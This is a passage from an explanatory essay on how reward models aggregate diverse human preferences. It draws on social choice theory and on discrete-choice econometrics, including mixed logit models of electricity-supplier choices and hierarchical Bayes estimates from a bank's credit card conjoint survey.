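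The reason is that the fit ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the dataset. Suppose three descriptions of Paris concentrate on food, art and romance. Raters prefer romance to art 60% of the time, romance to food 55% of the time, and art to food 70% of the time. Adding a second, nearly identical description of the food gives these averages:

| Description | Average win rate with one food answer | Average win rate with two food answers |
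|---|---|---|
| Romance | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Art | 55.0% | 60.0% |

No rater has changed their mind, but art moves into first place because it does especially well against food, which now counts twice. If all the raters shared the same tastes and followed the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of opponents would not matter, because the same score gaps would explain every win rate. Here no single set of scores fits all the win rates, so the fit gives more weight to the comparisons that appear most often.

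Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. They represent each answer as a point whose coordinates are computed from its text. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original and barely changes the other answers' weights. The researchers prove that fitting a reward function with these weights is robust to clones.

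They also tried it on the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but the average scores stayed roughly the same under the weighted fit.

The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they note that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so sharply into topics. Their proof also assumes that raters' opinions change little between neighbouring points. That assumption may fail for text. Adding "not" can reverse an answer's meaning with little change to its wording, and the weights would then treat a correct answer and a wrong one as copies.

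### An extra colour

Learning from pairs can also go wrong when the added answer is clearly worse than an existing one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) simulates five people choosing a favourite colour, three of whom prefer blue to red and two red to blue. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from these preferences and used them to train a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, through a reward model. The trained language model almost always answered blue.

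They then added green, which all five people ranked directly below red. Three people now ranked the colors blue, red, green, and two ranked them red, green, blue. Every query still compared two colors, and nobody's opinion of red and blue had changed, but the trained language model switched to answering red almost every time.

Including green raises red's score relative to blue's because everyone prefers red to green, while only three of the five prefer blue to green. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these preferences puts red about 0.3 ahead of blue and predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. The comparisons with green change the fitted odds between red and blue because a single set of scores has to fit all three pairs, even though the model assumes that green is irrelevant to those odds. Procaccia and colleagues' result does not cover this case, because near-duplicates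 in their sense have almost the same value to every rater.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a voting rule called a maximal lottery instead. A lottery gives each answer a probability, and it is maximal if, against any other lottery, a randomly chosen person is at least as likely to prefer its answer as the other's. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always answers blue. The researchers approximated this lottery by training a language model to win comparisons against its own answers, without scoring each answer. This version answered blue almost every time, with or without green. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the version trained on a reward model settled on one colour arbitrarily.

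Red could be the right answer, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. Zhao and colleagues' example of three answer styles showed that a majority's favourite can give people less total benefit than a compromise. But a vote on three colours does not measure how strongly anyone dislikes blue, and red would gain just as much if green were a pointless variant of red that the developer included.

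### Which records are exposed

When raters have seen more than two answers, reducing their judgments to pairs loses information, so some researchers want to train on the longer lists. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, describe how developers usually reduce these lists to pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank several answers, then split each ranking into all its possible pairs. In many academic studies, researchers score several answers with a reward model and keep only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

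Tang and Feng instead train a language model on either the single best answer from a list or the best few in order. One version uses the multinomial logit for the first choice, then applies it to the remaining answers for the second choice. Another uses a Mallows model, in which an answer's probability of being chosen falls by a constant factor for each better answer on the list, however much better those answers are.

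They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both versions and compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with another language model as the judge. Llama won 40% of comparisons after ordinary DPO on pairs, 48% after logit training on single best answers, and 53% after Mallows training on the best two. Much of this gain may come from longer answers, since the three methods reached 41%, 41% and 42% on a score that adjusts for length. Before that adjustment, the Mallows version won 49% even when trained only on pairs, so the longer lists of answers account for only part of its advantage.

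These results do not show whether the methods still work well when some answers are near-duplicates. One reward model supplied all the feedback, so there was no divided population whose votes a duplicate could split. Neither version groups similar answers. Tang and Feng list nested logit among the random utility models and say their framework can use any such model that can be fitted by maximum likelihood, but they did not test nested logit.

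The Oppenheimer numbers can illustrate how vulnerable each kind of record is to this problem. Suppose every query has one concise answer and three informative ones. 30% of raters put the concise answer first, 70% put it last, and all of them order the informative answers at random. The true share of raters who prefer an informative answer to the concise one is therefore 70%. The table gives the share that a logit model fitted to each kind of record would predict.

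| What the developer records and fits | Predicted share |
|---|---|
| One concise and one informative answer, as a pair | 70% |
| Best of four | 44% |
| Best of four, split into three pairs | 44% |
| Best two of four, in order | 65% |
| Full ranking, as a series of choices | 80% |
| Full ranking, split into all six pairs | 70% |
| Highest and lowest of four, as a pair | 70% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a choice among several answers into pairs might be more robust, though they warn of other possible flaws. In this case it doesn't change the result. Each rater who picks the concise answer gives it three wins, while each rater who picks an informative answer gives it only one loss, because the other two pairs are between informative answers. The concise answer therefore wins 56% of its pairs. A full ranking avoids this because raters who want information rank all three informative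 answers above the concise one, which adds three losses for it to the data. Recording the best two answers helps less as duplicates are added. With nine informative answers instead of three, the fit to the best two would also put the concise answer first.

Single picks from a list are therefore the format most vulnerable to near-duplicates, and they often come from people who choose as part of their job. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a person who is helping a customer. The person sends one of them or writes their own, and the developer can use the choice as training data. The person won't stop to rank the replies they didn't send, but the developer can still reduce the risk by removing near-duplicates before showing the list, which also makes the suggestions more useful. For data on pairs and full rankings, the remaining risk comes from which answers the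 developer collects. When raters have different preferences, including many similar answers can still change which of the other answers scores highest.

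## Households choosing an electricity supplier: mixed logit and pooled rewards

Several of the failures with near-duplicate answers happened only because the raters had different tastes. Economists have standard methods for measuring such differences, and still teach these methods with data from a survey about electricity. In the late 1990s, states such as California began to let households choose their electricity supplier, and new suppliers wanted to know what would persuade people to leave their local utility.

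*Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (Revelt and Train, 1999) analyses 4,308 choices made by 361 households. Each household chose 8 to 12 times, each time among four hypothetical suppliers. A supplier could be the local utility, another well-known company or an unfamiliar one. Some suppliers required a contract lasting a number of years, which guaranteed the price but carried a penalty for leaving early. Some charged a fixed price of 7 or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Others varied the price by time of day (11 cents by day and 5 at night) or by season (10 cents in summer, 8 in winter and 6 in spring and autumn).

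Revelt and Train estimated how much households cared about each feature on average, and how much this varied between households. The table converts their best-fitting estimates into cents per kilowatt-hour by dividing each one by the effect of price on utility, which they assumed was the same for everyone.

| Feature | Average value | Standard deviation | Households with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
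| One more year of contract | −0.24 cents | 0.44 cents | 29% |
| Local utility, not an unfamiliar company | +2.5 cents | 2.0 cents | 10% |
| Well-known company, not an unfamiliar one | +1.8 cents | 1.1 cents | 5% |

The average household would pay about a quarter of a cent more to shorten its contract by a year. A supplier that designed one contract for this household would make it short, although 29% of households prefer a long contract, perhaps as insurance against rising prices. The average household also treated the day and night rates as equivalent to a fixed price of 10.4 cents, and the seasonal rates as equivalent to 10.2 cents.

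The premium for the local utility is large compared with fixed prices of 7 to 9 cents. Revelt and Train note that only 1% of California's households had switched supplier two years after the market opened. That agrees with the survey, although inertia alone would have had the same effect.

Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, used the same data but let the effect of price vary too. Their estimates of the price effect for individual households averaged −1.04 for each one-cent increase, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so assuming the same effect for every household is a considerable simplification. They held back each household's last choice and used the individual estimates to predict it. They predicted 71–72% of these choices correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four suppliers.

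### Averaging the logit over tastes

Both studies use a mixed logit, a logit model whose taste weights vary across people according to an estimated distribution. Write β for one household's weights and x for a supplier's features. If we knew β, the probability of choosing supplier i would be the ordinary logit formula:

L(i | β) = exp(β·x(i)) / sum over suppliers j of exp(β·x(j))

The household makes T choices with the same tastes and fresh noise each time. The probability of the whole sequence y is therefore a product:

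P(y | β) = L(choice 1 | β) × L(choice 2 | β) × … × L(choice T | β)

Researchers cannot observe β, so they average this product over the distribution of tastes in the population. Its density is g(β | θ), where θ stands for the means and spreads:

P(y | θ) = ∫ P(y | β) g(β | θ) dβ

This integral usually has no exact formula. Revelt and Train approximate it by simulation, in a procedure called maximum simulated likelihood:

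1. Start with a guess for θ, meaning an average and a spread for each taste.
2. Draw one complete set of tastes from that distribution.
3. For one household, calculate the logit probability of each choice it made under those tastes, and multiply the probabilities together.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for many draws and average the products.
5. Take the logarithm of this average, do the same for every other household, and add up the results.
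6. Change θ and start again, until the total stops rising.

Revelt and Train use draws from a Halton sequence, which covers the distribution more evenly than random numbers and so needs fewer draws for the same accuracy.

The order of multiplying and averaging matters because multiplying first takes into account which choices came from the same household. Suppose half of all households choose a short contract over a long one 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. If each household is asked once, 50% choose the short contract, the same as if every household were indifferent. If each is asked twice, 41% choose it both times, compared with 25% if every household were indifferent. A model that averaged before multiplying would predict 25% in both cases, so it could not use repeated choices to learn how tastes differ.

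The same two groups show how a mixed logit avoids independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If another supplier enters with an identical short contract, plain logit gives each of the three suppliers a third of the market. The mixed logit also keeps the odds between any two suppliers fixed within each group, but the new supplier takes most of its customers from the group that already bought short contracts. The long contract therefore keeps 44% of the market instead of falling to 33%.

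McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily well, as Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*. We can build such an approximation by treating the original model's noise, whatever its shape, as part of the tastes. We then multiply every utility by a large number, which leaves everyone's favourite unchanged, and add Gumbel noise, which is now too small to affect many choices. The result is a mixed logit that makes almost the same predictions as the original model.

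The theorem guarantees that some distribution of tastes will work, but researchers still have to find it. Revelt and Train tried four shapes and found similar averages, but the share of households with extreme tastes depended on the shape. With normal distributions, their estimates imply that about a third of households dislike the day and night rates more than a fixed price of 11 cents, the highest rate in the plan. Some people may dislike variable prices for their own sake, but Revelt and Train considered the spread unreasonably large. A lognormal distribution fit best, and it also rules out any household preferring the plan to free electricity.

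Letting tastes vary improves the fit considerably. On a subset of 1,195 choices, plain logit reaches a log-likelihood of −1,356, and a mixed logit with five varying tastes reaches −1,138 with only five more parameters. The typical probability that the model gives to the supplier a household chose rises from 32% to 39%, and to 41% if the model also allows tastes to be correlated. For example, people who value the local utility tend to value other well-known companies too.

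The electricity model has only six tastes, so fully describing how they vary together takes 21 numbers. The reward model described earlier, with 4,096 features, would need about 8.4 million. Huber and Train warn that computing time for simulated likelihood rises steeply as tastes are added, so a developer would first have to reduce the features to a few dimensions along which raters differ.

### A few types of household

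A latent class model replaces the continuous distribution with a few unobserved groups, each with its own tastes. The integral becomes a sum, in which w(q) is the share of the population in class q:

P(y) = sum over classes q of w(q) × P(y | β(q))

The model needs no simulation. The researcher chooses the number of classes, and fitting the model gives estimates of each class's size and tastes. *The Latent Class Multinomial Logit Model*, an online tutorial, fits three classes to the electricity data. The last two columns show what each class would pay, in cents per kilowatt-hour.

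| Class | Share of households | For a contract one year shorter | For the local utility, not an unfamiliar company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.06 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.07 | 2.0 |

Households in class 1 care mostly about who the supplier is, those in class 2 want to avoid being tied down, and those in class 3 react most strongly to prices. No class prefers long contracts, although the mixed logit estimates that nearly a third of households do. With only three classes, the model averages these households with others that dislike long contracts.

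The three-class model also fits less well than a mixed logit. Its log-likelihood is −4,338 with 20 parameters, while a mixed logit in *Exercise 3* (Train and Croissant, 2026) reaches −3,962 on the same choices with 11. More classes would narrow the gap, but each would add seven parameters.

### One reward for two groups

A pooled reward model is like plain logit in that it has one set of weights for everyone and treats disagreement as noise. This can make it prefer the wrong answer, even with unlimited data. Suppose 60% of raters favour answer A by 2 units of utility and 40% favour answer B by 4. The average rater favours B by 0.4, because

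0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

Each group follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The first chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second chooses it 1.8% of the time, so the share of all choices that go to A is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 53.6%

A reward gap of ln(0.536 / 0.464), or +0.14, reproduces this share. The reward model ranks A first, although B gives more utility on average.

The logistic function causes the reversal because it flattens out. A rater with a preference of 2 already chooses the favored option 88% of the time, and doubling the preference adds only 10 percentage points. B's supporters therefore care twice as much but choose their favored option only slightly more often. Varying the strength of the preferences, while keeping the groups at 60% and 40%, shows when the flattening matters.

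| A's supporters favour it by | B's supporters favour it by | Average gap | Share choosing A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 49.0% | −0.04 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.4 | 53.6% | +0.14 |
| 2 | 40 | −14.8 | 52.8% | +0.11 |

When preferences are weak compared with the noise, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and the fitted reward is close to the average utility. How often raters choose against their own preference shows how strong it is. If they never do, their choices show only its direction, so in the last row the reward model cannot reflect that B's supporters now care ten times as much. Pooling is therefore most dangerous on questions where people hold firm and opposite views.

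Pooling can distort scores even when all raters prefer the same response. If half the raters favour response A by 1 and half by 5, the average gap is 3, but a single reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives a gap of only 1.8. Gaps shrink most where raters differ most, so no single adjustment to the drift penalty can restore them all.

A small error in the reward can have a large effect after training. If A and B start out equally likely and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy gives A 81% of the time under the fitted gap of +0.14, but would give A 2% of the time under the true average of −0.4.

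### Counting wins

With more than two answers, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by average win rate, as it did with the descriptions of Paris. Voting theorists call this rule a Borda count. A candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and co-authors that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to raters with different tastes ranks answers by Borda count, not by average utility.

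The simplest case takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the developer gives every answer its own score and collects equally many comparisons of every pair. At the best fit, the slopes of the log-likelihood sum to zero for each answer, which means that for answer A

sum over rivals j of σ(r(A) − r(j)) = sum over rivals j of P(A beats j)

The right-hand side is A's Borda count, the average number of points it earns from a rater. Adding one half to both sides, for A's comparison with itself, makes the left-hand side a sum over all the answers. This sum is the same increasing function of the score whichever answer we start with, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

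In the earlier colour experiment, red wins 40% of its comparisons with blue and all of its comparisons with green, so its Borda count is 1.4. Blue wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, which gives it a count of 1.2. A Borda count rewards options that beat many rivals, regardless of how strongly people prefer them to those rivals.

Real comparison data rarely cover every pair equally, and reward models compute scores from shared features, so the fit only approximates this rule.

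### Majorities that go round in circles

Another way to combine different tastes is to ask which of two answers the majority prefers. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though each rater is consistent, and no set of scores for A, B and C can reproduce them.

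Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that only such cycles can prevent a set of scores from matching the majority's preferences. Without cycles, those preferences form a single order, which scores can reproduce. They also prove that with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle among the answers approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

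If each of three raters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three answers, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. Ten answers contain 120 groups of three, so we would expect between six and seven cycles among them.

Assuming that all rankings are equally likely is extreme, since it makes a rater as likely to put gibberish first as a correct answer. Liu and colleagues allow some rankings to be more likely than others, but still require every ranking to have some chance of occurring. Real raters agree about many answers, and a single cycle of three answers among thousands may do little harm if all three are good. Cycles are most plausible among answers of similar quality that appeal to different people, such as descriptions of a city that emphasise its food, art or history.

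A pooled reward can also fail to follow the majority when majority preferences contain no cycles. In the colour experiment, scores of 3 for blue, 2 for red and 1 for green would have agreed with the majority on every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranked the colours by their Borda counts instead.

Liu and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which models the probability that one answer beats another. Without a drift penalty, its target solution is the same as the maximal lottery. When no answer beats every other by a majority, this solution mixes several answers, which Liu and colleagues describe as preserving minority preferences. But when one answer beats every other by a majority, the solution always gives that answer. In the two-group example, it would always choose A, so the 40% who strongly favour B would never get B.

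### What a single anonymous choice leaves out

Ranking answers by average utility cannot produce a cycle, because each answer has a single number. But a developer needs to know how strongly people feel to calculate that average, and a dataset with one anonymous comparison per rater may not contain this information. The three populations below all choose A over B 53.6% of the time.

| Population | Average gap | Chooses A twice if asked twice |
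|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours A by 0.14 | +0.14 | 28.7% |
| 60% favour A by 2, 40% favour B by 4 | −0.4 | 46.6% |
| 48% favour A by 4, 52% favour B by 2 | +0.9 | 47.3% |

With one choice per person, the three populations are indistinguishable. Asking each person twice would separate the first population from the other two, but would barely separate the second from the third, even though their averages have opposite signs. Telling those two apart would take several more choices from each person or a very large number of people.

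A conjoint survey collects this information by varying the options. If a household accepts a three-year contract to save two cents, but not to save one, then avoiding the contract is worth roughly one to two cents to it. Researchers can fit a mixed logit even when each person chooses only once, if different people see different options. They must then infer the spread of tastes from how the share choosing each option changes between choice sets, and the result depends heavily on the shape they assume for the distribution of tastes.

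Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each rater takes to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence about the two options builds up as a random walk, with an average drift v equal to the difference in utility. The person chooses A if the total reaches b first, and B if it reaches −b first. The probability of choosing A is then σ(2bv), the Bradley-Terry formula again. But the model also predicts that people with stronger preferences decide faster. If b is one half, the raters who favour B by 4 would take 37% less time on average than those who favour A by 2.

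Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for a choice that took time t. The weight is roughly b/t − 1/b for quick choices, where b is the threshold that evidence must reach before a rater chooses, and it approaches zero for slow ones. If each choice of A counts as +w(t) and each choice of B as −w(t), the average over all raters is an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference. B's supporters are outnumbered in the example, but their choices are quicker and so count for more. The threshold is unknown, but researchers can estimate it from how rare very quick choices are, since evidence takes longer to reach a higher threshold. Echenique and colleagues prove that the method converges on the true average even if every rater is anonymous and chooses only once.

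They tested it on simulated choices and on an existing dataset in which people chose between rewards at different times. It performed as well as a version that was given b. A method using choices alone had a bias that more data did not remove.

Neither test involved comparing AI answers, and standard preference datasets don't yet include response times. When a rater compares two long answers, much of the time is spent reading. The paper discusses how to allow for time spent on things other than deciding, but reading time varies with the length of the answers and the rater's reading speed. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A hurried rater with a low threshold answers quickly and makes more mistakes, and the method would treat some of that speed as a sign of strong preference.

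### Whose utility, and in what units

Electricity suppliers often don't have to choose between customers with different tastes. Revelt and Train conclude that a market can support contracts of several lengths, with each company serving the households that like its terms. A developer who trains one language model on one reward has to decide whose preferences to favour when users disagree, unless the developer can personalise the reward.

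Echenique and colleagues argue for average utility. In the example, choosing B means that 60 people lose 2 units of utility each and 40 people gain 4 each, so B gives the higher total. They also see average utility as a way around Arrow's theorem, which states that no voting procedure based only on rankings can meet a few basic requirements of efficiency and fairness. They cite 1977 work by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who traced this impossibility to the assumption that utilities cannot be compared between people. If they can be compared, adding them up is a legitimate way to decide.

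The difficulty is that choices do not come with a common unit. A logit model measures each person's utility relative to the noise in that person's choices. Suppose B's supporters care no more than A's supporters, but are twice as consistent. Their preference of 4 would then be worth only 2 in the units that apply to A's supporters, and the average would become

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4

The choices are the same as before, but A is now the better answer. Averaging logit utilities gives more influence to people who choose consistently, whether or not they have more at stake. Response times don't remove this problem, because assuming that everyone has the same threshold is itself a way of comparing people.

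Consumer research usually makes the comparison in money instead, which gives a different result. In the three-class fit to the electricity data, the local utility is worth 2.5 units of utility to class 1 and 1.6 to class 3, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. In cents, the ratio is 2.9 to 1, because class 1 is less sensitive to price. If that is because its households have more money, averaging in cents gives richer households more influence. The prices that Whitfill and Slocum collected for AI answers have the same weakness.

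Majority rule avoids these comparisons by giving everyone one vote, but it gives someone who slightly prefers a livelier tone the same weight as someone whom the livelier answer would seriously mislead. A developer might reasonably follow the majority on a question of style, but ignoring the strength of people's preferences is harder to defend when a wrong answer could seriously harm a few of them.

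Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that research on reward models has focused on predicting preferences for new answers and neglected how to combine preferences when raters disagree. They take two approaches from voting theory. One lists properties a voting rule should have, such as ranking A above B whenever every voter does. The other measures distortion, the most utility a rule could lose compared with the best option, given the votes. Neither transfers directly, because an election has a fixed list of candidates and each voter usually ranks all of them, whereas a rater sees only a few answers and the reward model must score answers nobody has seen.

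Adapting a property from voting theory to reward models can implicitly settle the dispute between majority preference and average utility. In voting theory, a rule is Condorcet consistent if it always elects a candidate whom a majority prefers to every other. Dai and Fleisig's version for reward models requires A to score higher than B when the average difference in utility favours A by more than a set margin. They say that the average captures majority preference. But in the two-group example, with the margin set to zero, their definition would require the reward model to rank B first, although 60% of raters prefer A.

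## A credit card study: estimating one person's tastes from a few answers

A developer who can personalise the reward no longer has to choose between following the majority and following the average, but must estimate each user's tastes. Market researchers also need to estimate what a particular customer values, and most customers will answer only one or two dozen questions.

A regional US bank faced this problem when it considered offering credit cards outside its home region. Greg Allenby and James Ginter published the study in 1995, and *Hierarchical Bayes Models* (Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch, 2005) uses it as a worked example. The bank interviewed 946 of its customers by telephone. The cards varied in seven attributes: interest rate, reward programme, annual fee, issuing bank, rebate, credit line and grace period. The bank kept the actual rates and fees secret, so the published data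 have only labels such as "low" and "high".

Each question offered two cards that differed in just two attributes. One might have a medium interest rate and a medium annual fee, and the other a high rate and a low fee. Each customer answered 13 to 17 questions, for a total of 14,799 answers.

Each attribute had two to four levels. Measuring each level against a baseline gives 14 part-worths per customer, and an average of 16 answers is very little to estimate them from. No customer compared all the attributes, so one customer's answers alone could not give a full set of part-worths. For example, a customer who traded interest rates against fees never chose between rebates and credit lines. Estimating each customer separately can fail even for the attributes they did compare. If someone picks the lower fee every time, a larger part-worth for low fees always makes those answers more probable,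 so the best-fitting value is infinite.

### Borrowing from other people's answers

Hierarchical Bayes fills these gaps by estimating each person's part-worths jointly with the population distribution they come from. It combines two models. Within each person, choices follow the ordinary logit formula, with that person's own part-worths. Across people, the part-worths follow a normal distribution:

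β(h) = Γ × z(h) + ξ(h), where ξ(h) is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix V

β(h) is the list of customer h's 14 part-worths, and z(h) contains the customer's age, income and gender. The coefficients Γ describe how average tastes change with these characteristics. The matrix V describes how much tastes vary among people with the same characteristics, and which tastes tend to go together. Together the two models form a mixed logit like the one fitted to the electricity data.

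Bayes' theorem states that the probability of a set of part-worths given someone's answers is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of those answers given those part-worths. The prior for each customer is the population distribution. The researchers don't know that distribution either, so they put vague priors on its average and covariance.

This leaves about 13,400 unknown numbers, nearly as many as there are answers, and no formula gives their joint distribution. Researchers therefore use Gibbs sampling, which draws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others at their latest values. Without the demographic variables, it works as follows:

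1. Start with a guess for everyone's part-worths and for the population's average and covariance.
2. For each customer, propose a small random change to the part-worths. Keep it if the new values are more probable than the old ones, given the customer's answers and the current population distribution. Otherwise, keep it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two probabilities.
3. Draw a new population average from a normal distribution centred on the average of everyone's current part-worths. Its covariance is V divided by the number of customers.
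4. Draw a new V, based on how far everyone's part-worths lie from that average.
5. Go back to the second step and repeat thousands of times, then discard the early rounds.

The third and fourth steps do not use the answers, because the current part-worths already contain all the information the answers provide about the population. Huber and Train explain that researchers assume a normal distribution largely because it makes these two draws easy.

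Allenby and colleagues ran the simulation for 20,000 rounds, and it converged after about 6,000. The draws keep varying after that because they are samples from a distribution. The average of a customer's later draws is an estimate of that customer's part-worths, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. For customer 250, whom the researchers picked at random, the spread was wide. The draws for some tastes lay mostly on one side of zero, but those for a low fee and a high rebate were centred near zero.

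Ignoring this uncertainty makes predictions too confident. Suppose a customer's preference for one card over another has an estimated value of 2, with a standard deviation of 2. Putting the estimate into the logistic function gives an 88% chance of choosing that card. Averaging the function over the distribution gives 78%.

### How far an estimate moves

The population distribution pulls each individual estimate towards the average, which is called shrinkage. For a single taste, with normal errors, the combined estimate is

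w × (individual estimate) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

where w = population variance / (population variance + sampling variance)

The sampling variance measures the imprecision of an estimate based only on one person's answers. Suppose the population mean is 0.5, the population variance is 1, and that estimate is 2.0.

| Sampling variance | Weight on the person's own answers | Combined estimate |
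|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.875 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.7 |

With few or noisy answers, the estimate stays close to the population mean. As the person answers more questions, the sampling variance falls and the estimate depends more on their own answers. A larger population variance also gives those answers more weight, because an unusual estimate is then more likely to reflect unusual tastes. Logit choices do not have normal errors, so the simulation does not follow this formula exactly, but it shrinks estimates in the same way.

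The covariances let answers about one attribute inform the estimate for another. In the credit card study, customers who cared more about a low fee minded an out-of-state bank less. The variance of the taste for a low fee was 13.3, and its covariance with the taste for an out-of-state bank was 8.5. If we learn that a customer's taste for a low fee is 5 above average, we should raise our estimate of their taste for an out-of-state bank by 5 × 8.5 / 13.3, or 3.2, even if they never answered a question about such a bank. That increase nearly cancels the average customer's dislike of out-of-state banks.

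### The customers worth pursuing

The main estimates show how much the bank's customers differed. The standard deviations are for people of the same age, income and gender.

| Feature | Average part-worth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low interest rate, not high | +4.8 | 2.8 |
| Low annual fee, not high | +4.0 | 3.6 |
| Long grace period, not short | +3.3 | 2.3 |
| High rebate, not low | +2.4 | 2.9 |
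| Out-of-state bank, not their own | −3.6 | 3.7 |

Demographics explained little of the variation. The value women placed on a low fee was 1.2 higher than men's, which is a third of the standard deviation among otherwise similar people.

The bank would be out-of-state for customers outside its region, so it needed an incentive to offset the penalty of 3.6. The average customer's net gain would be 1.2 with a low interest rate and 0.4 with a low fee. A bank using a pooled model would therefore choose the low interest rate.

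But the bank did not need to win over the average customer. Marketing to someone pays only if the expected response times the profit per response exceeds the cost of reaching them. The customers who switch are mostly those with unusually strong preferences. Allenby and colleagues use a net gain above 10 as an illustrative threshold. A low interest rate gives 4.5% of customers a gain that large, and a low fee gives 7.5% of them one.

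The low fee wins at the extreme because people who care about fees tend not to mind a distant bank. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance:

- low fee: 13.3 + 13.5 + 2 × 8.5 = 43.8, a standard deviation of 6.6
- low interest rate: 8.0 + 13.5 + 2 × 1.9 = 25.3, a standard deviation of 5.0

If the taste for low fees were unrelated to the taste for out-of-state banks, only about 3% of customers would pass the threshold with a low fee. (The published variances imply a correlation of 0.63 between the two tastes, although Allenby and colleagues report 0.80.) On these figures, the low interest rate attracts more people than the low fee at any threshold below about 3.7, so it would be the better offer if customers were cheap to reach.

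Counting extreme customers from shrunken estimates would also give the wrong answer. If each person's own answers had a weight of one half, the estimates would vary less than people's real tastes, and only about 2% of customers would appear to pass the threshold with a low fee. Allenby and colleagues avoid this by counting across all the simulation's draws for every customer, because the draws preserve the full spread of tastes.

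### Shorter questionnaires

Fitting a separate regression to each person requires more answers than there are part-worths. Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, tested whether hierarchical Bayes could estimate part-worths from fewer answers. They took people's ratings of a full set of product profiles and deleted some at random. Even when too few ratings remained to fit separate regressions, the method still recovered individual part-worths and the differences between people. They also let the amount of noise vary from person to person, since people use a rating scale differently.

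They then worked out how to divide a fixed budget between more people and more questions each. When everyone rates the same profiles, the best design uses more people and fewer questions if tastes vary a lot compared with the noise in the answers. We can see why with a single taste. The squared error in its estimated population mean is

(taste variance + noise variance / answers per person) / number of people

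More answers per person reduce only the noise, while more people reduce both parts. If recruiting a person costs money as well, the error is smallest when

answers per person = √((noise variance × cost of recruiting) / (taste variance × cost per answer))

If recruiting a person costs as much as collecting 16 answers, and the noise variance is four times the taste variance, each person should answer eight questions. If the variances are equal, four questions are enough.

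This calculation is about the population. Adding people improves the estimate of one person's tastes only until the population distribution is well known. Suppose tastes have a variance of 1 across people and the noise in each answer has a variance of 4. The remaining variance in our estimate of a person's taste is then 0.5 after four answers from that person and 0.2 after 16, however many other people take part. A developer who wants to know how much raters disagree should therefore collect a few comparisons from many people, but one who wants to personalise a reward also needs enough comparisons from each user. Both need to record which rater made each comparison.

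Lenk and colleagues assumed that the length of a questionnaire doesn't affect how well people answer it. They note that most research finds people answer worse when questionnaires are longer, which makes short ones even more valuable.

### Types or a continuum

A latent class model can also produce individual estimates. It uses a person's answers to calculate the probability that they belong to each class, then averages the classes' part-worths, weighted by those probabilities. Andrews, Ansari and Currim compared this method with hierarchical Bayes in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (2002), using simulated consumers whose true part-worths they knew. Each dataset contained 150 consumers who rated 18 or 27 products. In the main analysis, the consumers came from two or three groups with different tastes, and the researchers varied the noise, the sizes of the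 groups and how much their tastes differed.

| Method | Typical error in part-worths | Range of individual estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 1.13 | none |
| Separate regression for each person | 0.78 | not reported |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| Latent classes | 0.30 | 2.0 |

Overall, hierarchical Bayes and latent classes did not differ significantly in these errors or in predicting ratings of new products. Latent classes did better with three groups, with groups that were far apart, and with noisy ratings. The separate regressions fitted the original ratings best but predicted new ones worse. In the noisy datasets, they explained 81% of the variation in the ratings, although only 65% of it came from real preferences.

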